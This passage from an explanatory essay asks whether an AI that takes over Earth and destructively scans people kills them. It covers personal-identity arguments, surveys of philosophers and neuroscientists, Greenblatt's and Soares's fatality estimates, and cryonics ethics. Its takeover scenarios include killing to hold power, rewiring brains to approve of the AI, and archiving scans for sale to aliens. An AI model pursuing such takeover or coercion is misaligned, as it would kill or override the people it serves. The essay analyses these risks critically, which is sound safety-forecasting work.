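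On this view, making a second copy kills no one, but the number of people in the classroom on Monday depends on what the AI does on Tuesday. Weir (2024) notes in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* that countless people might be sharing your body now and could separate later. Olson thinks this sort of ontology may be the best defence of uploading, but it implies that a great many objects exist. If any collection of stages makes up a thing, then even without a scan there is already a thing that consists of Olson until midnight and his computer afterwards. Optimists still have to explain why the series of stages that runs through an upload is a person when the series that runs from Olson to his computer isn't.

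Lewis hoped to show that caring about psychological continuity is the same as caring about one's own survival. In Parfit's counterexample, as Weir describes it, a person is uploaded to two computers, one of which is soon destroyed. On Lewis's view, two people shared the life before the scan, and one of them dies when that computer is destroyed. The other lives on and is psychologically continuous with the life they shared. The person who died therefore has a continuer, in the sense Parfit cares about, but did not survive. Lewis conceded that in such cases the most a person can rationally want is for somebody continuous with them to live.

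Parfit argued that if one upload would be as good as ordinary survival, adding another can't make the outcome as bad as death. He asked, "how can a double success be a failure?" Embryo twinning gives this some support. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, about one early embryo in 200 splits into twins, neither of which is the same individual as the original embryo, and it's not obvious that anything died. Chalmers thinks that treating a non-destructive upload as this kind of division is the optimist's best reply to the duplication argument, although it raises awkward questions about which of the two resulting people would own the original person's house.

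Some philosophers resist Parfit's step from branching to the claim that identity doesn't matter. Ernest Sosa compares him to someone who stops loving cubes after learning that they are just six-sided solids with square faces, when the sensible response would be to start loving such solids. Weir answers that someone who values amethyst, believing it prevents drunkenness, could reasonably value it less after discovering that it is ordinary violet quartz. Mark Johnston proposes that we can extend our self-concern to both products of a division as a special case, while still holding that identity normally matters. But Weir observes that these special cases would be very common in a world full of uploads.

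The pessimist can answer more directly that Parfit's question about double success assumes the single upload was a success. Someone who thinks a single destructive upload is a death will think a double one is also a death, followed by the creation of two people instead of one. Parfit's argument does show that non-branching theories are unsatisfactory, because under them we should care enormously about survival even though it depends on whether someone ran a second copy.

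Weir thinks this leaves advocates of uploading with a dilemma. People want to be uploaded because they want to go on living, in the all-or-nothing sense that they either will or won't be there tomorrow. But the usual reason for thinking an upload would be the same person is that a person is nothing more than certain continuities. If Parfit is right about what follows from that, those continuities have only modest value, which shrinks as they weaken.

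### How philosophers answer the question

In October and November 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers put the matter to a large group of philosophers. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives the wording as "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" The survey also asked about a teletransporter, which destroys a body and builds a duplicate out of new matter. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives these figures for respondents who accepted or leaned towards each answer:

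| Question | Respondents | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading | 1,016 | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.8% |
| Teletransporter | 1,575 | 35.2% | 40.1% | 25.5% |

The rows add up to slightly more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer. Among those who took a side on uploading, about twice as many considered it death as considered it survival.

These are the views of the survey's respondents, not of philosophers in general. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report that 23% of the 7,685 people they invited completed the survey, and that most respondents worked in the analytic tradition. Uploading was one of 60 additional questions. About 300 respondents received it in their compulsory set, and most of the others saw it because they chose to answer extra questions. People who volunteer for extra questions may differ from those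 who don't.

The wording also doesn't specify whether the replacement is gradual or whether the emulation is conscious. In the same survey, 39% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 27% rejected it or leaned against it. Some of those who answered "death" may therefore have expected the emulation to feel nothing. The teletransporter question avoids this problem because the machine produces a living human being, and death's lead falls there from about 27 percentage points to five. The two groups of respondents weren't the same, so the drop is only suggestive. Followers of Parfit might also answer "death" while thinking that such a death is about as good as surviving.

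Chalmers's figures from an earlier survey, in 2009, suggest why respondents answered as they did. Among philosophers who favoured a psychological view of identity, 67% said that people survive teletransportation and 22% said that they die. Among those who favoured a biological view, 12% said that people survive and 70% said that they die. Given that the psychological view was the most popular in 2020, with 44% against 19% for the biological view, surprisingly few respondents thought uploading was survival. Perhaps many of them hold the narrow version of the psychological view, which requires the brain to continue, or doubt that an emulation would have a mind.

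A poll like this can show that the death view is mainstream, so it would be wrong to claim that experts agree uploading would save people. But the majority could still be mistaken, and Bourget and Chalmers decline to offer their results as a guide to the truth because it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on it.

### If the scanner kills

If the death view is correct, an AI that destructively scans eight billion people kills them all. If it then runs the scans, it creates up to eight billion new people without saving anyone. The teacher's upload would be a real person, with a favourite song and a sick brother to worry about, but she would be wrong about her own past. She never taught a lesson, because she came into existence in a computer an hour after the teacher died.

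The teacher might still prefer this to nothing. Her upload could finish the marking, and people who remember Earth would keep its languages and jokes alive. People write wills and have children for similar reasons, which can matter a great deal to someone who is going to die. But she would still die, and whether the upload's happiness could make up for her death is a separate question.

If the death view is right, a considerate AI should use a non-destructive scanner, which makes the same upload as a destructive one and leaves the teacher whatever time she has before construction reaches her town. An AI that wasn't sure which view was right would still have a reason to avoid destructive scanning, or to delay it as long as it could if it had no other method.

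Gäb thinks no existing theory can settle whether the upload would be him, but he would probably still accept the offer on his deathbed, because he would have nothing to lose. The teacher would be in the same position if the AI were certain to repurpose the planet. But she is healthy, has perhaps forty years left, and faces death only because the AI wants to build something where she lives.

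## Whether preserved humans should be counted as killed

Anyone who forecasts how many people an AI takeover would kill has to decide how to count the people it preserves. If an AI destroys a schoolteacher's brain by scanning it and somebody runs the scan a century later, the forecaster could count her as dead or as a survivor, and has to choose even though philosophers don't agree about personal identity. Writers on AI risk have made this choice in different ways, mostly in footnotes and comment threads. The choice matters because some of them also tell the public that everyone will die.

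### Scans for sale to aliens

In Soares's 2022 scenario, a paperclip-making AI sells its stored scans of human brains to friendly aliens, who give the scanned people somewhere to live. Soares thinks humans might do the same if they had built a superintelligence that shared their values and it came across an AI that had wiped out its makers.

Even with this ending, Soares describes humanity as having got itself killed and then relying on the competence and compassion of aliens. On this view, people die when the AI takes the planet, and the aliens later rescue people who are already dead.

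Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a fellow researcher who has long warned that superintelligence would be lethal, return to the idea on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they imagine an AI that values humans as relics and preserves their brains "in amber", or keeps a digital file of how their atoms were arranged. Neither archive sounds to them like a great outcome. The most plausible story they know in which humans go on living again involves a sale, in which aliens buy a copy of the record of Earth and run the people in it for their own purposes. They say the digitised humans in the alien zoo could then debate whether it was "technically true" that everyone died.

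Yudkowsky and Soares joke about the debate but don't say who would win it, even though their book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mostly expect a superintelligence to kill people rather than preserve them, and they don't consider the zoo a happy ending.

Soares had been more definite in a 2023 post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, and in the discussion below it. Every plausible future he knew of for humanity involved something he counted "pretty squarely" as death, such as a fire that consumes your body and the bodies of everyone you love. Aliens might later restore people, but he classed that as an exotic afterlife. He also wouldn't count people as spared if the AI cared slightly about something like humans and built an optimised imitation of them. He compared this to humans who decide to preserve the environment but redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer.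 They might be pleased with the result, but it wouldn't be the environment they set out to preserve.

These two verdicts need different support. Even an optimist about uploading can accept the one about the imitation, because it may not be psychologically continuous with anybody who lived on Earth. The verdict about the restored scan is harder to defend, because if the wide psychological theory is right and the scan is faithful, the teacher is alive in the aliens' territory, however long she spent in storage. Soares relies on what people ordinarily mean by "death" rather than arguing against that theory, and most people would surely use the word for what happened to her body.

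### Greenblatt's estimates and his definition of death

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the 2025 essay on fatalities for Redwood Research, thinks the outcome is much less certain. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of the people then alive to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. The first figure is an average over possible outcomes, so he isn't predicting that an AI would kill half of humanity and spare the rest.

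He builds the estimates from the three causes of death that the essay distinguishes:

- **Industrial expansion** kills about 30% of people on average. Half of that comes from a 15% chance of extinction, and the rest comes from outcomes in which some people survive.
- **The takeover itself**, including killing to hold on to power, kills about 25% of people on average if expansion hasn't already caused extinction. It carries a 5% chance of extinction.
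- **An active wish to kill people**, or to do something equivalent to them, adds roughly a 4% chance of extinction.

Together these give about a 25% chance that everyone dies. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, which adds about 26 percentage points and brings the expected share of people who die to about half. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. The estimates depend heavily on his view that an AI would probably care at least slightly about keeping humans alive, and that a slight preference would often be enough because sparing them takes so few resources.

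One reader of the essay objected that a takeover is unlikely to kill close to half of humanity. The comparison was to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, with few in between. This reader estimated that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. That estimate grouped outright extinction with a tiny remnant of humanity living in something like a zoo, so this reader, too, had to decide which outcomes to count together.

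In a footnote, Greenblatt counts an upload as a death only if the person didn't consent to it and wouldn't be fine with it on reflection. This includes people who would reject it because they strongly dislike what happens to them afterwards. He also counts some changes to living people as deaths, such as rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI.

Suppose the AI uploads the teacher and her brother in the same way and treats them equally well. She would accept this on reflection, but he wouldn't, because he thinks the upload is somebody else. On Greenblatt's definition, only the brother has died. This would be a very strange account of what death is, since a person can't normally survive a lethal procedure by approving of it. The definition makes more sense as a way to count deaths without settling the metaphysics. It relies on each person's considered view, so the total is roughly the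 number of people to whom the AI does something they would consider as bad as death.

The definition also combines whether a person survives with whether she would accept the life she gets, and these questions may have different answers. If the teacher's upload is miserable and she would have refused such a life, Greenblatt counts her as dead. But if she is the person in the simulation, she has survived, and so the misery is hers. A forecaster who recorded only a death would leave out her suffering, which is what was wrong with the outcome. Greenblatt adds that people might suffer things that aren't death but are just as bad or worse.

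The answer also depends on whose reflection counts. An AI could build uploads that were delighted with their situation, but their approval would be weak evidence of what the people it scanned would have accepted. Greenblatt's treatment of rewired brains suggests that he would discount such approval. The forecaster then has to guess what billions of people would have thought about a procedure most of them have never considered. Whether an AI could justify scanning them by making the same guess is a separate question about consent.

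Archives fit the definition less well. Greenblatt takes uploading to mean digitising a brain and emulating it, so a scan that is never run doesn't qualify for the exception, and the person scanned presumably counts as dead. A scan that is run very late is harder to classify. Greenblatt counts a takeover as causing extinction only if every human is dead within 300 years of it, but Soares's aliens might not arrive for a billion years. If the people in storage count as dead in year 300, humanity has gone extinct, even if the aliens later revive some of them in a zoo. If they don't, nobody can settle the death toll until the aliens arrive or the archive is lost.

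Greenblatt used a different rule in an earlier comment below Soares's 2023 post, where he did not count people as killed if the AI cryonically preserved everyone's brain and revived people later. He gave a 50% chance that an AI that had taken over would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone, which makes extinction about one in three. He later lowered his estimates to roughly 40% for the death of more than half of humanity and 20% for more than 99%.

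That exclusion depends on whether people come back, and Greenblatt didn't say whether they would accept it. The exclusion is easier to defend than a similar one for uploads. A revived patient has the original brain, so even someone who thinks survival requires the same brain could agree that the patient survived, whereas a destructive scan leaves no brain to revive. The two sets of estimates use different rules, so the difference between them may not come entirely from a change of mind about what AIs would do.

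### How one outcome produces different death tolls

Suppose an AI destructively scans all eight billion people and stores the scans for a century. It then runs every scan accurately, in a pleasant simulated world, for as long as each upload wants to continue. Suppose three-quarters of the original people would have accepted this on reflection and a quarter would not have.

| Rule for counting | Deaths | Share of people |
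|---|---|---|
| Everyone whose body and brain the AI destroys has died, which is close to Soares's usage | 8 billion | 100% |
| Only those who would reject the upload on reflection have died, as in Greenblatt's 2025 footnote | 2 billion | 25% |
| Nobody who later returns has died, which extends Greenblatt's 2023 exclusion from frozen brains to scans | 0 | 0% |

The middle figure could be anywhere from 0%, if everyone would have accepted the upload, to 100%, if nobody would have, even though the AI's actions are the same in both cases.

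This can distort a forecast. A forecaster might think that, after a takeover, there is a 30% chance that the AI kills everyone and keeps nothing, a 40% chance of the outcome just described, and a 30% chance that it leaves everyone alone. That forecaster should report expected deaths of 70% under the rule about bodies, 40% under the rule about reflection, and 30% under the rule about return. Two forecasters who agree about every event could therefore report figures 40 percentage points apart because they use different rules.

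The dispute is mainly about what AIs will want, not about the meaning of "killed". Greenblatt thinks an AI might well keep people alive in their own bodies, since that would also take few resources. Another commenter on the Redwood Research essay gave no more than a 10–15% chance that an AI would have any reason to keep humans around, and suspected that an AI with some trace of concern for people would simulate crude humans who praised its work all day. A forecaster could make these disagreements easier to see by giving separate probabilities for people living on in their bodies, people running as uploads, people in storage, and people of whom nothing remains, so that readers could apply their own views about death.

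### The dispute over saying that everyone dies

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has chosen a simpler message. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI says it wants policymakers to understand that building misaligned smarter-than-human systems "will kill everyone, including their children". It rejects advice to be more diplomatic because it believes the message is true. The plan included a short book for general readers and an online reference for the nuance the book would have to leave out, and the book and website that followed fit that description. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the alien zoo in public, but readers have to search for the discussion.

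Critics objected to this way of talking in the 2023 discussion. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but put the chance at more like 50% than 99%. Another commenter pointed out that being put in an alien zoo is much like being left alone while the AI takes the rest of the universe. If Soares thought the zoo was plausible, he seemed to have moved from arguing that the AI would kill people to arguing that the future would be bad even if it didn't.

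A commenter then argued that it would be dishonest for Soares to tell people they will almost certainly die if that isn't so. According to the commenter, most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the "cosmic endowment", meaning the resources of the reachable universe, while Soares cares more about the endowment. He would therefore be frightening people into supporting a cause that matters to him for a different reason. The commenter compared this to climate activists falsely claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill the entire human race.

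Soares replied that his post was only meant to explain why an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them, and he added a sentence at the top saying so. He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that humanity would survive with little technology, confined to the solar system. But he thought that people restored by aliens would still have died first. He said that most people profess belief in an afterlife and still warn their friends about lethal dangers without mentioning it.

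In a later exchange he said he was often happy to add that an AI might sell your brain state to aliens, but didn't think he had to every time. Someone who tells you to wear a seatbelt doesn't have to mention exotic theories in which nobody can ever die. In his view, such possibilities don't belong in every conversation about events that people would ordinarily call "pretty deathlike".

The seatbelt comparison is partly right, because a warning would be useless if it had to cover every strange way in which a death might turn out not to be final. But whether an AI stores and sells scans is part of what a forecaster of AI takeover is trying to predict, and Soares himself calls it plausible, whereas belief in heaven plays no part in a forecast of road deaths. Someone who says that everyone will die should have an answer when asked whether they mean that nothing of anyone will remain. Soares has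 partly accepted this, saying elsewhere that he was somewhat persuaded that never mentioning stored brain states could mislead people. Yudkowsky says he sometimes mentions that an AI might store scans and sell them to aliens a billion years later.

The caveat about storage is also easier to leave out than the caveat that people might go on living in their own bodies. Someone who hears "everyone dies" and later learns that the speaker expected an archive might reasonably feel that the warning was accurate enough. They would have a much better complaint if the speaker had thought bodily survival quite likely. One critic compared the slogan to campaigning against Vladimir Putin under the name "Putin not-kill-everybody-in-US-ism". You might have excellent reasons to stop Putin from gaining power, but the name would suggest that you expected him to kill every American.

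None of these critics thought a takeover would be acceptable. Greenblatt wrote that it would be "totally insane" to rely on an AI sparing people. He doubts that learning whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people should change what most readers do, and Christiano said much the same about a 10% versus a 90% chance of billions of deaths. If anything, this supports the critics' point about honesty, because advocates of preventing a takeover lose little by describing the outcomes accurately if their case is strong either way.

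### Whether ordinary people would see a difference

The argument resumed in 2024 in the comments on MIRI's strategy. Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, suggested that most reasonable people would treat "some humans may survive as brain scans, and someone may do cruel things to them" as equivalent to everyone being killed or worse, and would consider it nitpicking to insist on the distinction. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He was willing to disregard survival if an AI kept people only to torture their uploads, but he understood Greenblatt to be describing a future in which humans get a solar system or two and live decent lives there. Greenblatt confirmed this, though he stressed that a horrible and violent conflict was also reasonably likely.

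Another participant thought that Sotala and Habryka were answering different questions. Habryka was saying that the difference mattered, while Sotala was predicting whether an average, reasonably smart person would think so. They also had different outcomes in mind. One commenter observed that when people at MIRI allow that an AI might not kill everyone, they tend to picture brain states stored on a hard drive until someone buys them. Others picture survivors of a violent coup living fairly normal lives under AI surveillance. This commenter expected an average person to find the hard drive outcome much more alarming, and not necessarily for bad reasons.

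For people who care mainly about the long-term future, the two outcomes can look almost the same. One participant argued that if humanity keeps one part in 10<sup>23</sup> of what it might have had, it has lost practically everything. Another was unsure, because imagining every star exploding felt very different from imagining the Earth exploding. The difference would probably matter to the teacher and her brother, who live on the Earth.

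Sotala may still be right about what most people would say, but his example includes cruelty, which makes the answer too easy. It would be more informative to ask people to compare ordinary death with a destructive scan that somebody later runs accurately and kindly, and then with a scan that stays in storage forever. Nobody in the exchange cited a survey that had done so. The poll of philosophers on uploading doesn't answer the question either, because it didn't sample the general public or mention storage.

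## What an archive keeps and what a stored person loses

Suppose the AI stores the schoolteacher's scan and nobody runs it for a century. We need to know whether the file contains enough to run before we ask whether she is dead in the meantime. If the scanner missed whatever holds her memories, the dispute about identity hardly matters, because no upload made from the file could remember her life.

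### What a scan would have to record

A destructive scan captures a brain at a single moment. It can record how the neurons connect and perhaps which molecules they contain, but not the brain's activity, which has stopped. The scan can therefore preserve memories only if the brain keeps them in its physical structure.

Long-term memories probably depend on something stable. Patients keep their memories after surgeons cool them until their brains show no electrical activity. In experiments on learning, blocking protein production during or shortly after training disrupts the memory, but blocking it six or more days later doesn't affect recall.

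Neuroscientists haven't established how the brain physically stores memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, list several candidates. The brain might store a memory by changing the strength of its synapses, the junctions between neurons, or by growing new ones. It might also use chemical changes inside cells, the ion channels that affect how readily a neuron fires, the insulation around nerve fibres, or the mesh of molecules that surrounds some neurons. Several of these may work together or back one another up. When tissue from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, is cooled, the tiny spines on which many synapses sit disappear from mature neurons, then grow back in the same places when the tissue warms up. The positions of the spines at a given moment may therefore not be the whole record.

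These possibilities require very different scanners. If wiring and synaptic strength are enough, the AI can ignore most of the chemistry. If individual molecules matter, a scanner that recorded only the wiring would produce a file that looked complete but lacked the teacher's memory of their sixth birthday.

### What neuroscientists and doctors expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 came from a group that had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 had contributed to a computational neuroscience conference. The researchers told respondents to assume that aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes a brain with chemicals and then cools it for long-term storage, had worked perfectly on a laboratory animal.

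| What might be possible in theory | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Decoding at least some long-term memories from the preserved brain | 41% |
| Building an emulation that reproduces the animal's long-term memory behaviour, using its brain structure and recordings from other members of its species | 40% |
| Building the same emulation with electrical recordings from that animal's own brain cells | 62% |

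The 41% figure is a poor summary of what neuroscientists think about decoding memories, because their answers clustered around 10% and 75%. While 70.5% of respondents accepted that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, only 45.6% agreed that a complete static map of a brain, including its molecules, would be enough to read out even one specific memory, and about a third disagreed.

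Only 12.1% of the memory specialists and 7.3% of the conference group responded, so the sample may be unrepresentative. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited the bias towards preservation enthusiasts. The researchers are not neutral, since Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book advocating the abolition of death. McKenzie explains in *how likely is brain preservation to work* that they ran the survey partly because it is unclear how much the public should trust any one person's opinion on the question.

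Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 334 American physicians in October 2025 for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026). They described an elderly patient of sound mind whose preservation began within minutes of cardiac arrest. Tests showed that the brain was intact down to its synapses and the distribution of key molecules. The physicians' median estimate was a 25.5% chance that a significant amount of the information behind the patient's memory and personality remained, such that revival might be technologically possible even in the distant future. Asked more simply whether preservation could allow some form of revival, 27.9% found it plausible and 47% implausible.

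The physicians' lower figure may reflect the question they were given rather than greater scepticism about memory. Their question combined the survival of information with the possibility of reviving a patient, while the neuroscientists' questions were about decoding or emulating a brain. Physicians who knew more about preservation gave higher estimates, but that could be because knowledge increases confidence or because people who already like the idea read more about it. The researchers recruited everyone through one paid online platform, and only in the United States.

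Both surveys measure opinion, since nobody has revived a preserved human brain or emulated one. The closest thing to a direct test used the roundworm *C. elegans*. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* reports that worms that had learned a behaviour still showed it after scientists cooled them into a glass-like state and revived them. Nobody has independently replicated the result, and the worm has about 300 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain.

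The surveys are still useful for thinking about a superintelligence, because their main questions concern what is possible in principle. The neuroscientists' median forecast of 2125 for the first human emulation is less useful, because an AI that could take the planet apart might do neuroscience much faster than people. Unlike anyone trying to preserve the dying, the AI would be scanning healthy people, so it could record their brains at work first. The neuroscientists' median estimate rose from 40% to 62% when they assumed such recordings were available.

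### The state of brain emulation

Those recordings may be harder to make than the scan. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) found that as of September 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing individual neurons. The best recordings covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's nervous system. Recording a whole mammalian brain in this detail faces severe physical limits because the animal has to stay alive, whereas a microscope can scan a chemically fixed brain slowly.

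Researchers have completed wiring diagrams, called connectomes, for the worm and the fruit fly. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human piece was about the same size, or 0.00007% of a brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but leaves open much of how they respond, so it falls short of an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem. Models built on the fly's connectome have predicted some of the circuits behind feeding and grooming, but any fly has those behaviours, and an emulation of the teacher would also need the memories that only she has.

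An AI could also discard details of people's brains to save storage. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that detailed images of one human brain would need at least two zettabytes, or two trillion gigabytes. Eight billion brains would need at least 16 billion zettabytes, or about 125 million with the best compression they report. An AI could save far more space by extracting a model of each brain and deleting the images, but it would have to know which details it could safely lose.

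The AI might not use brains at all. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an "emulation" only if it behaves like the original because it reproduces the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A model that only matches the original's outputs is a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An AI could build a similar model from the teacher's emails and lesson plans, and her brother might talk to it for weeks before it made this kind of error, such as describing a holiday they never took.

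### Whether a stored person is dead

Now suppose the teacher's file contains everything an emulation would need. The answer most favourable to the AI comes from cryonics, the practice of storing people at very low temperatures after legal death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. In *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992), Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who supports cryonics, published an information-theoretic criterion of death. It counts a person as dead only if the structures that encode their memory and personality are so disrupted that nobody could recover the information even in principle. Someone whose heart has just stopped isn't dead in this sense, but someone who has been cremated is.

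Merkle's *Information-Theoretic Death* compares such a person to a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. The computer stops working, but its contents survive in the magnetic pattern on the disk, and somebody could repair it with enough effort. Merkle also argues that a finite number of bits can completely describe a brain, because a brain is a physical object of limited size. A digital file could then describe a mind as an MP3 file describes a piece of music, and the information-theoretic criterion for death would apply to scans as well as frozen brains.

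The extension needs more than a complete description. Engineers could record every bolt in a bridge before demolishing it and later build an identical one, but the plans couldn't carry traffic in the meantime. Merkle's criterion also has an odd result if the scanner leaves the teacher unharmed and she is killed later, when construction reaches her town. It implies that she isn't dead as long as the file is readable.

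A tardigrade, a tiny eight-legged animal, can dry out until its metabolism apparently stops, then return to normal when it gets wet. In *What it is to die*, Gilmore argues that the dry animal is neither alive nor dead. On this account, being alive requires active vital processes such as metabolism, which the dry tardigrade lacks, but dying also requires losing the capacity for those processes, which it keeps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) prefers to call a frozen embryo alive because it keeps that capacity. The two accounts differ over whether a suspended organism is alive, but agree that suspension isn't death.

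Neither account helps the teacher much. Gilmore stresses that the dry tardigrade is mostly undamaged and needs no repairs to start up again. A chemically fixed brain would need extraordinary repairs, and a destructive scan leaves no organism to restart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a closer case, a machine that chops someone into cubes, cells or atoms, stores the pieces, and later puts them back exactly as they were. The teacher's scanner preserves less than this machine, since it doesn't keep the atoms. Yet according to the encyclopedia, even if the same person existed again after reassembly, they wouldn't exist while their atoms were in storage. The machine would bring them back from the dead rather than restart a paused life.

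These are accounts of how organisms die, so someone who thinks a person survives through psychological continuity might reject them. But it isn't obvious that a file has a psychology. A woman in dreamless sleep isn't thinking about her brother, but she still knows his name, because her brain can produce it when she wakes. The file can't produce anything until someone supplies a computer and a program that can read it.

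Andrade and Campo Redondo (2023), in *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect*, consider the objection that St Augustine put much of his life into his *Confessions*, which is still in print, yet he is no longer with us. They reply that the book leaves out most of him and can't do what an intelligent being does. The first point distinguishes the book from a good scan, which leaves out very little. The second gives some support to the view that an archive is only a record, because a scan that nobody is running can't hold a conversation either. An archive is a much better record than a memoir because somebody could use it to build a working mind, but it has no mental life until they do.

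The ordinary meaning of "death" complicates this further. Gert (2006) holds that death is irreversible by definition, so anyone whom future doctors revive was never dead. If the same applies to uploads, and an upload would be the same person, then whether the teacher is dead today depends on what the AI does next century. Likewise, the people whose scans the robots keep in *AI 2027* would have died only if nobody ever revived them. IEET's *The Death of Death* suggests a more practical description of a frozen patient who might one day be repairable: "missing and probably dead, but possibly retrievable". That seems about right for the teacher too, if a faithful upload would be her. Her brother therefore has reason to guard the vault, though he would be unwise to expect her to be revived.

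### Patients who want to be preserved before they die

Bioethicists have discussed the related choice of some people with brain cancer to seek preservation before the disease destroys more of the brain. Thomas Donaldson, who was active in cryonics, learned in 1988 that he had a brain tumour. He expected it to destroy part of his brain before it killed him, so in 1990 he sued for the right to have his body preserved while he was still alive. He lost, but his cancer went into remission, and a cryonics organisation preserved him in 2006. Kim Suozzi, who was 22 and had a different brain cancer, hastened her death by refusing food and fluids. She died after 11 days, and cryonicists then preserved her.

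Minerva and Sandberg (2017), in *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia*, use "cryothanasia" for ending a terminal patient's present life by preserving them in the hope of reviving them later. They conclude that many objections to euthanasia don't apply, because the doctor is trying to give the patient more life rather than end it to stop suffering. Many physicians seem open to something similar. In the 2025 survey, 44.3% thought it should be legal to start preservation before cardiac arrest for a terminally ill patient who had requested it and was already unconscious from the drugs used in assisted dying. Another 28.8% thought it shouldn't be.

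Minerva and Sandberg also propose a rule for when the gamble is rational. Take the healthy years the patient would give up and divide them by the healthy years they would gain if revival worked. If the result is smaller than the probability of success, the patient should accept. With a 1% chance of gaining ten years, it makes sense to give up at most a tenth of a year. With a 1% chance of gaining eighty, the limit is 0.8 years. (The paper gives eight years for that case, which is a slip: its own rule implies about ten months.)

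The teacher has forty good years left. If her upload would also have forty, she would break even only if success were certain. If it would have four hundred, she would need better than a 10% chance of success. But if the AI will reach her town in three weeks whatever she decides, she gives up only three weeks for a chance at forty years, so any chance of success above about 0.15% is enough.

So whether the offer is terrible or excellent depends on what would happen if she refused. Donaldson's doctors had no control over that, because his deadline came from a tumour, but the AI controls the teacher's deadline. Minerva and Sandberg wouldn't recommend cryothanasia to a middle-aged person who wanted it only because they were ageing or curious about the future, unless people generally agreed that the odds and the extra lifespan were high enough. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted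 dying* separates patients who want to die to end their suffering from those who are "dying to live". The teacher is in neither group, because she could go on living if the AI let her.

### What a scan that never runs saves

The ancient philosopher Epicurus argued that death can't harm the person who dies, because once they are dead there is nobody left to suffer it. The usual modern reply is the deprivation account, according to which death is bad for someone when it deprives them of a good life they would otherwise have had. Even if the teacher died painlessly in her sleep, her death would be bad for her because she would miss forty years of teaching, quarrelling with her brother and listening to her favourite song.

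On this account, if nobody ever runs her scan, she misses the same forty years she would have missed if the AI had burned her brain. This is true even if Merkle is right that she isn't dead, because a person in permanent storage, like a dead person, has no lessons, quarrels or songs. At most, the file fulfils a wish to leave something behind, which a memoir could also do. If an AI archived everyone and never ran the scans, its assurance that it had stopped everyone from dying might be correct on Merkle's definition, but those people would still have lost everything that made death worth avoiding.

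Delay is less serious if the teacher eventually gets her forty years, because she experiences none of her time in storage, even if it lasts a century. But she might wake to find that her pupils' files had decayed or that nobody had scanned her brother. Minerva and Sandberg observe that preserved patients would most likely rather have gone on living among friends and family in a familiar world. An upload might have a good life in a strange world and still be worse off than before.

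They treat the loss of personal identity as a separate harm of death. They would say that a patient revived with no memories had in a sense died, though they think this partial failure would still be better than ordinary death. An upload without the teacher's memories might also have a happy life, but most of that happiness would belong to someone else.

### Putting a number on preservation

It helps to combine these possibilities into a single figure, the preservation value. This is the share of what a person would lose by dying that preservation saves for that same person. It is 1 if preservation saves everything, 0 if it saves nothing, and negative if the result is worse than death. A simple estimate multiplies four things:

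*Preservation value = chance that identity carries over × fidelity × chance of being run × how good the upload's life is compared with the life lost*

Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that a conscious upload of the teacher would be her, the scan captures 0.8 of what matters about her, and there is a 0.25 chance that anyone runs it. Suppose also that the upload's life would be as good as the one she lost, which counts as 1. In expectation, preservation then saves 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.1 of what she would lose by dying, which is equivalent to four of her forty years.

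These inputs are only illustrative, and the surveys can't supply them. The neuroscientists' 40%, for example, is a probability that a faithful emulation is possible, so it can't stand in for the share of a person that a scan captures. The formula is more useful for showing what an AI would have to change:

| What happens to the scan | Calculation | Preservation value |
|---|---|---|
| It has a one-in-four chance of being run | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 | 0.1 |
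| The AI runs it straight away | 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 × 1 | 0.4 |
| The AI runs it for one week out of a possible forty years | 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| Nobody ever runs it | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0 × 1 | 0 |

A better scanner doesn't help an archived person if the AI doesn't intend to run the scan. Raising fidelity from 0.8 to 1 increases the first figure only from 0.1 to 0.125, while a firm commitment to run the scan increases it to 0.4.

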